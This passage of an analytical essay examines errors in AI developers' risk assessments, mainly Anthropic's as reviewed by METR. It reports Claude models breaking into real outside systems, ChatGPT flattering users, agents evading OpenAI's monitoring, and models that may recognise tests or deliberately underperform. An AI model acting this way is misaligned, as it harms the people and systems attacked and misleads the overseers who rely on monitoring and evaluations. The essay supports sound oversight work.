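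An analyst who uses both the multiplier and the added term will count some risk twice if the past ratios behind the multiplier include arguments that failed outright, because the multiplier then already covers part of the risk of such failures. The analyst can avoid this by calculating m from the cases where the reasoning held up and f from the share where it did not. Sorting the cases requires finding out why each prediction was wrong, which a list of predictions and outcomes doesn't show.

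## Errors found in AI developers' risk assessments

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind that developers assess, so nobody can calculate a correction factor for developers' risk estimates by comparing them with outcomes. But outsiders, and sometimes the developers themselves, have found mistakes in the evidence behind the estimates, and these mistakes form a small data set.

Most of the errors found come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and publishes risk reports assessing the catastrophic risk from them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so Anthropic's long list of errors partly reflects its openness. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found several of the errors. Its reviews of Anthropic's reports began with *Review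 of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and the latest is *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

| Date | What the developer said or assumed | What emerged later | The original was | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI: an update to ChatGPT was ready for release | It flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days | Too reassuring | Users |
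| October 2025 | Anthropic, in private: training had put negligible pressure on a model's written reasoning | The pressure may not have been negligible | Too reassuring | Anthropic, after METR asked |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: its tests for misbehaviour were sensitive enough to rely on | They had missed some minor misbehaviour | Too reassuring | METR |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: staff did not think a model could automate research | One "no" was a missing answer | Too reassuring | METR |
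| February 2026 | Anthropic: risk from chemical and biological weapons was very low | Low, because filters had been off for some traffic | Too reassuring | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: risk from misalignment was very low | Low, in the August report | Not established | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | Anthropic: its models had broken into outside systems in three incidents | There was a fourth | Too reassuring | Anthropic, while collecting files for METR |
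| 2026 | Anthropic, to Congress: a misconfiguration explained the break-ins | The models' behaviour was also at fault | Too reassuring | Anthropic |
| August 2026 | Anthropic: AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research | "Roughly two" would have been more informative | Too reassuring | METR |

Eight of the nine errors made a model or its safeguards look better than the later evidence did. They vary greatly in importance, and none has shown that a model was too dangerous to release.

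### METR's first three reviews

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, was "very low, but not fully negligible". Part of the argument was that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. The model works through a hard problem in writing before it answers, so anyone reading that text should notice a plan to do harm. This safeguard weakens if training has rewarded the model for keeping such plans out of the text.

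METR therefore asked how much pressure training had put on the written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. Nobody outside the company could have discovered this from the published tests.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, and Anthropic's revisions dealt with many of them. Of the twelve in the final version, three are requests for a clearer explanation, and nine concern arguments that were too reassuring. For example, Anthropic had cited how easily the model could be tricked into breaking its rules as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR replied that the two have little to do with each other. In none of the twelve did METR say that Anthropic had exaggerated a danger. METR considered three of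 the twelve significant, but it still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low.

In March 2026 METR reached a similar verdict on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but thought several supporting claims were weak. It worried most that a model might recognise a test and behave better than it would elsewhere. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

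METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Five months later, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real outside system in January. This happened during a security test before release, so METR's statement about public use was still correct, but the model's record was worse than either organisation had known.

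The third review, in May 2026, was the most critical. It dealt with the risk that AI could automate research, including AI research, faster than people could control the results. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low.

Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff about the model's abilities and counted one missing answer as a "no". Counting it that way makes little difference by itself. If the other 15 people all said no, the upper limit on the share of similar staff who would say yes is 18 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, and a sixteenth "no" lowers it to 17 percent. METR had larger objections to the small sample, the wording of the questions and the coarse choice of answers, and its earlier research had shown that people answer such questions poorly.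 METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research long before it automated all of it.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence gathered after the release, including METR's own tests of the model. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic was therefore probably right, but it published its conclusion before it had good enough evidence.

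### Filters that were off for eleven months

Anthropic runs filters, called classifiers, meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on conversations with contractors hired by outside vendors to rate and test the models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access without the filters and produced around 133 million exchanges. Many of the vendors could not have screened out a person seeking such a weapon.

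The cause was a software setting meant for internal use, which turned off both the filters and the logging that would have revealed what the filters missed. This was a common-cause failure of two safeguards. Anthropic's February 2026 report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Like the water treatment building in Miller's account, the hazard lay outside the area the analysts had examined.

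Afterwards, Anthropic used one of its models to search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but most came from Anthropic's own teams or people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clear misuse. The company thinks the gap is very unlikely to have caused any harm.

Even so, it raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low. Its reason was that the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". There was a second problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained access to models outside their assigned work, and for about two weeks their access included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic learned of this access from an outside tip.

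The August report also raised the rating for misalignment from very low to low, but this is weaker evidence of an earlier error. The new rating covers newer models, and Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. It raised the rating because of uncertainty after several incidents in security tests, and senior staff disagreed about whether to do so. A higher rating can be correct even if the most likely level of risk has not changed, because more uncertainty raises the average risk. But if Anthropic's arguments are sound, the August rating is slightly too high.

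### The incident that the first search missed

Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a partner's mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and announced three incidents in July. In August, while collecting files to share with METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

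Anthropic then ran a simple search for signs of internet access on about 481 million transcripts and had a model review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. This scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. That is much better evidence than the first search provided, but four incidents are a small test, because a scan that misses a third of such incidents would still find all four about one time in five.

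Anthropic's explanation changed as well. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later retreated from this claim (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security but also two faults in the models: a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning, here meaning that the models discounted signs that the systems they were attacking were real.

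If the misconfiguration was the whole explanation, correcting the connection would remove the danger. But if the models were also at fault, they may cause harm in other places where everything is configured correctly.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

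METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with this estimate but left out how close it was to two. If the true figure were equally likely to be above or below 1.97, the chance that it exceeded two would be nearly half. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but the chance would still be higher than "not yet" would suggest to a reader. Rae and colleagues imagine a practitioner whose audience similarly hears a number without its conditions.

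METR also studied the speed-up directly. Most of its team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. The part of the estimate based on benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on an assumption about how hard the test questions were.

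This study does not prove that the August statement was wrong, because it includes models that came after the July cut-off and AI was not the only cause of the faster progress. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase. If progress became twice as fast overall, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast, which is below the figure in Anthropic's statement.

METR agreed with the report that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models rather than on what it had seen from current ones. The filing therefore does not settle whether the July models had crossed it.

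Outsiders can't resolve the argument either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

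In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model behind ChatGPT that praised users excessively and encouraged their doubts and impulses. The company's standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the update, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it, and then admitted that it had given the testers' concerns too little weight. None of its release tests measured flattery, so good results on them were no evidence that the problem was absent.

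In an outside review described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitored the AI agents that its own staff used. They found several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring, and learned that it did not yet cover one major kind of training. OpenAI later extended it to that training. A risk estimate that assumed complete monitoring would have been too low.

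In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a safety case based on inability. They gave models five tests of getting around oversight and eleven of understanding their own situation. They argued that a model that fails such tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly working against its developer. None of the models did well enough to cause concern.

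Errors in an inability argument are more likely to understate risk than to overstate it. A model may fail a test because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little computing time, or because it deliberately performed badly. In its first review, for example, METR thought that Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long programming tasks if an expensive set-up ran it many times and combined the answers. Tests can also overstate risk, because a model that saw the questions during training will look more capable than it is. Developers can search the training data for leaked questions, but they can't try every way of getting a better performance. Underestimating a model matters less when its measured ability is far below the dangerous level. METR thought that even reliably completing hour-long tasks would leave Opus 4 far short of the ability needed for serious sabotage.

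### How far the sample is tilted

All eight errors with a clear direction made the assessments too reassuring. If errors were equally likely to be too reassuring or too alarming, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. That calculation assumes the errors are independent, but they are not, because seven come from one company and two concern the same break-ins.

The reviewers were also more likely to find errors that understate risk than errors that overstate it. METR's job is to ask whether a reassuring conclusion has enough support, so it has little reason to look for exaggerated dangers. Suppose the two kinds of error are equally common, and reviewers find 80 percent of those that understate risk and 20 percent of those that overstate it. The chance that eight discovered errors all understate risk is then 17 percent, so such a record would be unremarkable.

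Developers also mainly consider ways they might have underestimated risk. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) names four limitations of its misalignment assessment, including the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. None of the four is that the company might have overestimated a danger. This is partly unavoidable, since a risk already rated "low" leaves little room for overestimation.

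But the absence of overstatements may be partly real. Before publication, staff may have checked selectively, correcting errors that exaggerated danger but not the understatements METR later found. Only the early drafts could show whether this happened.

Anthropic asked one of its own models to review the draft of its August misalignment assessment, with access to internal messages and documents. According to The Next Web, the review called the assessment candid and largely faithful, but found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also noted that Anthropic had removed an informative incident from the public version. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published them. A model assessing the safety of models like itself has a conflict of interest that would be expected to bias it towards reassurance, so its criticisms are more credible than its praise.

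The headings in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* mention other lapses that the company reported, including agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources and a production run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour. The number of known errors is a poor way to compare companies, because a developer that admitted less would have a cleaner record but might be no safer.

### Why METR still accepted most conclusions

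In all five reviews, METR agreed that the risk was low or very low. If the supporting arguments were as weak as METR said, its agreement needs an explanation.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

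In the formula with an added term for argument failure, METR was in effect saying that f, the chance that the argument is unsound, was high, but that r, the risk if it is unsound, was low. Suppose f is 30 percent and r is 1 in 1,000. Argument failure adds 3 in 10,000 to the risk. If a more capable model raises r to 1 in 50, argument failure adds 6 in 1,000, twenty times as much. An error that does little harm in an assessment of a weak model can therefore be serious when a developer reuses the argument for a stronger one.

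The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low, because even a risk as high as 5 percent a year would most likely not have caused one yet.

### Forecasts of AI progress

The risk if a safety argument fails depends on what models can do, so a developer that expects slow progress will tend to expect low risk. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while the leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much.

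| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September |

Todd was more optimistic about AI's progress than most forecasters but still predicted that more than two thirds of the mathematics problems would remain unsolved. The actual share left unsolved was 6 percent.

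METR's staff made a similar mistake. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they had not expected a substantial speed-up at Anthropic until they found one. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast during the year. When reviewers and developers both forecast too small a speed-up, the reviewers' agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

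Tests that have become too easy can produce the same error. According to The Next Web, this had happened to Anthropic's clearest tests of ability by August 2026, and they no longer registered improvements. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly, a better model gets almost the same score, so any resulting error understates progress.

Todd's results cover one period of unusually fast progress, and the forecasts in it were not independent, because progress that is faster than almost everyone expects makes almost all forecasts wrong in the same direction. At other times, AI forecasts have greatly overestimated progress. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines could do any work a man could do. A developer that corrected its next forecast by the errors of 2025 and 2026 would be assuming that progress will keep exceeding expectations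 by as much.

Forecasts that underestimate AI progress don't understate every risk, because they also underestimate how much AI can reduce risk. More capable models can help people find software flaws before attackers do, or monitor other models. But developers can use these defences only after someone has built them, while a new model may bring a new danger on the day it starts running.

### Dangers that AI developers overstated

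In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but withheld the largest version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse on a large scale. It then released bigger versions in stages. In August two recent graduates built a copy with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

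The fear that people would misuse GPT-2 was too great for that model, whose longer texts often stopped making sense. It was less mistaken about language models in general, since people have used later ones for spam and propaganda. OpenAI had also not said that serious harm was likely, and it presented the delay partly as an experiment in how to release such models. The delay left other researchers without the full version for nine months. The episode was more an overcautious decision than a false estimate.

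In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training to make biological weapons, though it had not concluded that the model could. In Anthropic's own trial, people who used Opus 4 had scored about 2.5 times as high on their plans for acquiring such a weapon as people with only the internet. OpenAI took a similar precaution with a model it released that July.

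*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by the research organisation Active Site, tested whether AI models help novices carry out laboratory work, which is much harder than writing a plan for it. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with only the internet. Over eight weeks, they attempted the kinds of task needed to build a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

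This result suggests that the developers' fears about novices were overstated for the models of mid-2025. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

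The results were very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A developer that looked only at such tasks would probably overstate how much AI helps a beginner in the laboratory. If it looked only at the laboratory trial, it could miss how much AI helps someone who already has laboratory skills.

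Neither result shows that the 2025 precautions were a mistake, because a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never appears, as with the 1976 vaccination campaign. Anthropic chose to act before it had established the danger, so it accepted that some of its precautions would prove unnecessary. The main drawback was that its filters sometimes blocked legitimate questions, whereas wrongly dismissing the danger could have led to many deaths.

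The models in the laboratory trial are also several generations old. Amodei wrote in October 2026, in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, that Anthropic had since seen "concerning results" in trials of how much its models help with biology, and had blocked potential attempts to misuse them for weapons. Anthropic's August report said that its models might significantly help the people the company worries about.

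The same report makes it harder to judge whether the earlier warnings were accurate. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. It now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and the company says its models do not meet this description. The help that the company now considers it possible for its models to give might have been enough to cross the old threshold.

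## How AI developers could allow for one-sided error

AI developers can't calculate a correction factor for catastrophes, so those whose assessments tend to understate risk have to address each cause of the error separately. An impartial reviewer can't check a hazard that nobody has listed, and a longer list won't help if the developer can withhold the reviewer's findings.

### An allowance for hazards nobody listed

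A risk report usually lists ways a model could cause a catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely. The developer could add an estimate of the risk from everything not listed. Its staff would probably guess too low, since both the students and the mechanics who saw incomplete fault trees moved less than half of the missing branches' share to "other".

A log of minor incidents gives a better starting point. Suppose a developer has logged 20 cases of a model doing something it should not have. The cases followed nine pathways, five of which occurred only once. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a method for wartime codebreaking that estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Here that gives 5/20, or about a 25 percent chance that the next incident will follow a new pathway.

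If the same share applies to catastrophes, and the listed pathways carry a risk of 3 in 10,000, the unlisted ones add 1 in 10,000. As in the cold store example, the developer should keep that 1 in 10,000 fixed, even if better monitoring reduces the risk from the listed pathways.

The main weakness is extrapolating from minor incidents to catastrophes, which may happen in quite different ways from minor ones. The log also omits incidents that nobody noticed, and a more capable model can do things its predecessors could not, so 25 percent is more likely to be too low than too high.

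Developers can also find more hazards by testing models earlier in development. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this practice misses harm a model could do inside the company before release, as well as weaknesses in the company's controls. Apollo, which tests models for deception, says such testing could not have caught the problem behind the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

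### Checking reassuring results as hard as alarming ones

Suppose a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards if a model cheats on more than 2 percent of tasks. Software flags 26 of 1,000 transcripts as cheating. Staff reread the 26 and clear nine as false alarms, which leaves 1.7 percent, and the model passes. But nobody has read the other 974, and if the software missed ten cases among them, the true rate is 2.7 percent.

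A developer who reread 200 of the unflagged transcripts, chosen at random, would on average find two of the ten, enough to suggest that the model had failed. The chance of finding none is still about one in ten, so a developer with a result this close to the limit should read more transcripts.

Staff also need to decide beforehand which runs count as broken, how many attempts a model gets and what score triggers a safeguard. Otherwise they can make these choices after seeing which ones let the model pass. If a developer has a good reason to change a rule later, as Anthropic did with its threshold for novel weapons, it can report the result under both the old rule and the new one.

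A developer could test whether its reviewers are even-handed by planting errors in a draft. The LIGO project ran a similar test in 2010, when a few members secretly added a fake signal to the data from its gravitational-wave detectors. Hundreds of colleagues analysed the signal for months and drafted a paper before learning it was fake. A developer could plant ten errors that exaggerate a model's risk and ten that understate it, then remove them all before publication. If reviewers caught nine of the exaggerations and four of the understatements, the developer would have good reason to suspect selective scrutiny, because even-handed reviewers would produce a gap that large in that direction only about 3 percent of the time.

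### Blind analysis

Physicists often go further and hide the result from themselves until they have finished checking. In the 1930s Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of an electron's charge to its mass. The answer depended on an angle inside the apparatus, so he asked a machinist to set the angle near 340 degrees and measured it exactly only at the end.

In 2005 the physicists Joshua Klein and Aaron Roodman reviewed the modern versions. In one, a computer adds a secret number to the result. Suppose the real result is 8.3 and the secret number is 5.9, so the team sees 14.2. If repairing a faulty sensor changes this to 14.6, the team knows that the repair matters, but not whether it moved the result closer to the value they expected, so they can't stop looking for faults just because the result matches their expectations. In searches for rare events, physicists instead hide the part of the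 data where the events would appear and use the rest to choose their selection rules.

Robert MacCoun, a psychologist, and Saul Perlmutter, a physicist, urged other sciences to adopt blind analysis in a 2015 article in *Nature*. One method they described, scrambling the labels on the data, would suit tests of AI models:

1. The developer writes down how to score misbehaviour, which runs to discard and what score requires action.
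2. A colleague outside the team mixes the new model's transcripts with those of two older models and replaces the models' names with letters.
3. The analysts score the transcripts, repair faults in the test and discard broken runs without knowing which letter stands for the new model.
4. They agree that the analysis is finished and stop changing it.
5. The colleague reveals the names, and the developer publishes the result. If anyone finds a mistake after that, the developer publishes the figures both with and without the correction.

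Analysts may recognise a model from its style, which would partly unblind them. A transcript might also show something that needs an immediate response, so one person outside the team should see the real results throughout, as a monitoring committee does in a medical trial. Blind analysis also doesn't help with hazards that nobody thought to test for.

### Evaluators' independence at Anthropic and OpenAI

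None of these procedures removes the developer's interest in a low estimate. In Gujarat, false reports became much rarer once factories no longer chose and paid their auditors. The equivalent for AI would be an evaluator the developer can't choose, pay or silence.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. It announced that METR had begun work inside the company. Six METR staff have offices, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限*, 2026). METR receives no payment from Anthropic and takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, but Anthropic did choose it.

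Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the terms, gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures as examples. METR is allowed to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

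OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with four organisations in November. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because a finding about a model is of little use to the public once its successor has replaced it.

The four organisations have different terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine their developer's control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter review of OpenAI's internal tests and says the access is not "employee-like". METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire will analyse what happens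 inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

| Evaluator | Staff and time | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can disclose about this |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, ongoing | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff, four months | Confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions; what employees say, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | How redactions and refusals to confirm limit its conclusions |
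| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff | Non-public information; all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can't demand a redaction from Apollo just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, only computing and other facilities, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But the ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious weakness, because the public would learn nothing about a dangerous model that OpenAI used only for its own research.

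NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the evaluator Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two discuss anything substantial. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that employees "help you find your blind spots" and that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that the industry has no standards for such arrangements yet. The restriction on contact with employees probably hides hazards missing from the safety analysis more than it hides bad results, because evaluators can complain about a refused request but not about a problem they never hear of.

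Pressure can also come from the working relationship. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Any of the four could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. METR admits that it offered this option and challenged few redactions because it needed good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk, but it stands by its conclusions.

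All four companies stayed in the scheme. But suppose ten had joined, three assessments were alarming, and two of those three companies withdrew. Readers would see one alarming result in eight instead of three in ten. Announcing an assessment before it begins, as OpenAI and its evaluators did, makes a missing report obvious.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. Gyges says that METR has too few staff and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest if it were bound by the rules for accountants.

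In its terms, published a month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic gave up any veto, which met part of the complaint. METR has also criticised Anthropic's reports severely, so it doesn't approve them automatically. The main objection still holds, though. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. METR also has no power to make Anthropic stop, although it can give the public better information about the company. A regulator could address these problems by assigning evaluators itself, paying them from a levy on all developers and giving them a legal right of access.

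### Claims that somebody can score

METR accepted the same risk rating, "very low but not negligible", in its 2025 review of the report on Claude Opus 4 and its 2026 review of the report on Opus 4.6. The shared rating doesn't show whether the two risks were equal. If "very low" covers everything from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the newer model could have been a thousand times as dangerous as the older one and still received the same rating.

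Such words also mean different things to different people. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, asked colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

Nobody can calculate a correction factor from a verbal rating, because the rating contains no number to compare with what happened. Even if a regulator knew that developers understate risk fivefold, it could not multiply "very low" by five. When Anthropic moved a rating from "very low" to "low", readers learned the direction of the correction but not its size.

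A scoreable claim specifies an event, a deadline, a probability and the person who will decide whether the event happened. Claims about a catastrophe will almost never be settled, but claims about smaller failures can be. The right-hand column gives invented examples.

| Usual kind of claim | Scoreable version |
|---|---|
| The risk from misaligned behaviour is very low | There is a 10 percent chance that by 30 June an outside evaluator will confirm that one of the company's models entered another organisation's system without permission |
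| Monitoring is effective | Monitoring will catch at least 90 of 100 sabotage attempts that outsiders plant next quarter |
| AI has not yet greatly accelerated research | The best estimate of the speed-up is 1.9, with an 80 percent chance that it is between 1.4 and 2.6 |

A public log could list every safety claim a developer makes, with its date, its outcome, any correction and the name of whoever found the error. The log would need to include claims that proved right and claims that exaggerated danger. Readers can't work out how often a developer is wrong from a list of known mistakes, because they don't know how many claims the developer made in total.

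Suppose the log contains 40 claims that each give a failure a 10 percent chance, so about four failures should occur. If twelve occur, the developer's estimates were about three times too low. If the failures are independent, the true ratio of actual to estimated risk probably lies between 1.6 and 5.2. The developer could use this ratio to correct its estimates for failures of this kind. To apply it to a catastrophe, analysts would also have to estimate how often a small failure would become a large one, as they did with near-accidents at reactors.

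Developers could improve their scores by making easy predictions, so an evaluator or regulator should write some of the questions. It should also require a log from every developer, because otherwise the company that discloses the most will look the least reliable.

### Publishing evidence or verifying conclusions

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that outsiders should concentrate on checking developers' conclusions. Cotra thinks the companies' current claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover every important question about losing control of AI. Cotra would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses, test them and publish as much of the evidence as they can.

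Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but could judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Cotra expects three benefits. Rival companies could copy safety methods that they can't easily discuss in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from fast progress, could join the debate. And the public could tell a good evaluator from a friendly one. The third benefit is the most direct answer to Gyges, because social ties matter less when strangers can check the work.

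Redaction is the main obstacle to publishing evidence, as it was when METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secret. In those cases, the public has to rely on someone's conclusion. But if evaluators publish evidence without recording a conclusion, nobody can later score their judgment. Evaluators can do both by publishing what evidence they can and stating, as a number, what they conclude from all the evidence, including what they can't publish.

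### Whether safety cases harm honest thinking

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects", making people reason worse, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reply on behalf of safety engineering in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They agree that a badly made safety case becomes "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already taken, but say that making a proper one involves gathering evidence about hazards from the start of design until the system is retired.

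Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In many AI safety cases, the only argument is that the finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They also found a published AI safety case that placed evidence directly under a claim, with no argument to connect them.

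Their reply explains what a good safety case should look like, but Greenblatt worries about what people under pressure will write. Experienced defence companies produced the Nimrod's safety case, and they still began from the belief that the aircraft was safe. Ibrahim Habli, one of the three, had earlier co-written the paper that said there was only poor evidence that safety cases improve safety. Starting earlier should at least help with missed hazards, because engineers can still change the design when they find one. It would not by itself stop them from looking harder for evidence that the design is safe than for evidence that it isn't.

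Some AI researchers have suggested that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, noting that the British Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Even so, a second team that benefits from finding faults would directly counter selective scrutiny, provided that someone neutral judges between the two teams.

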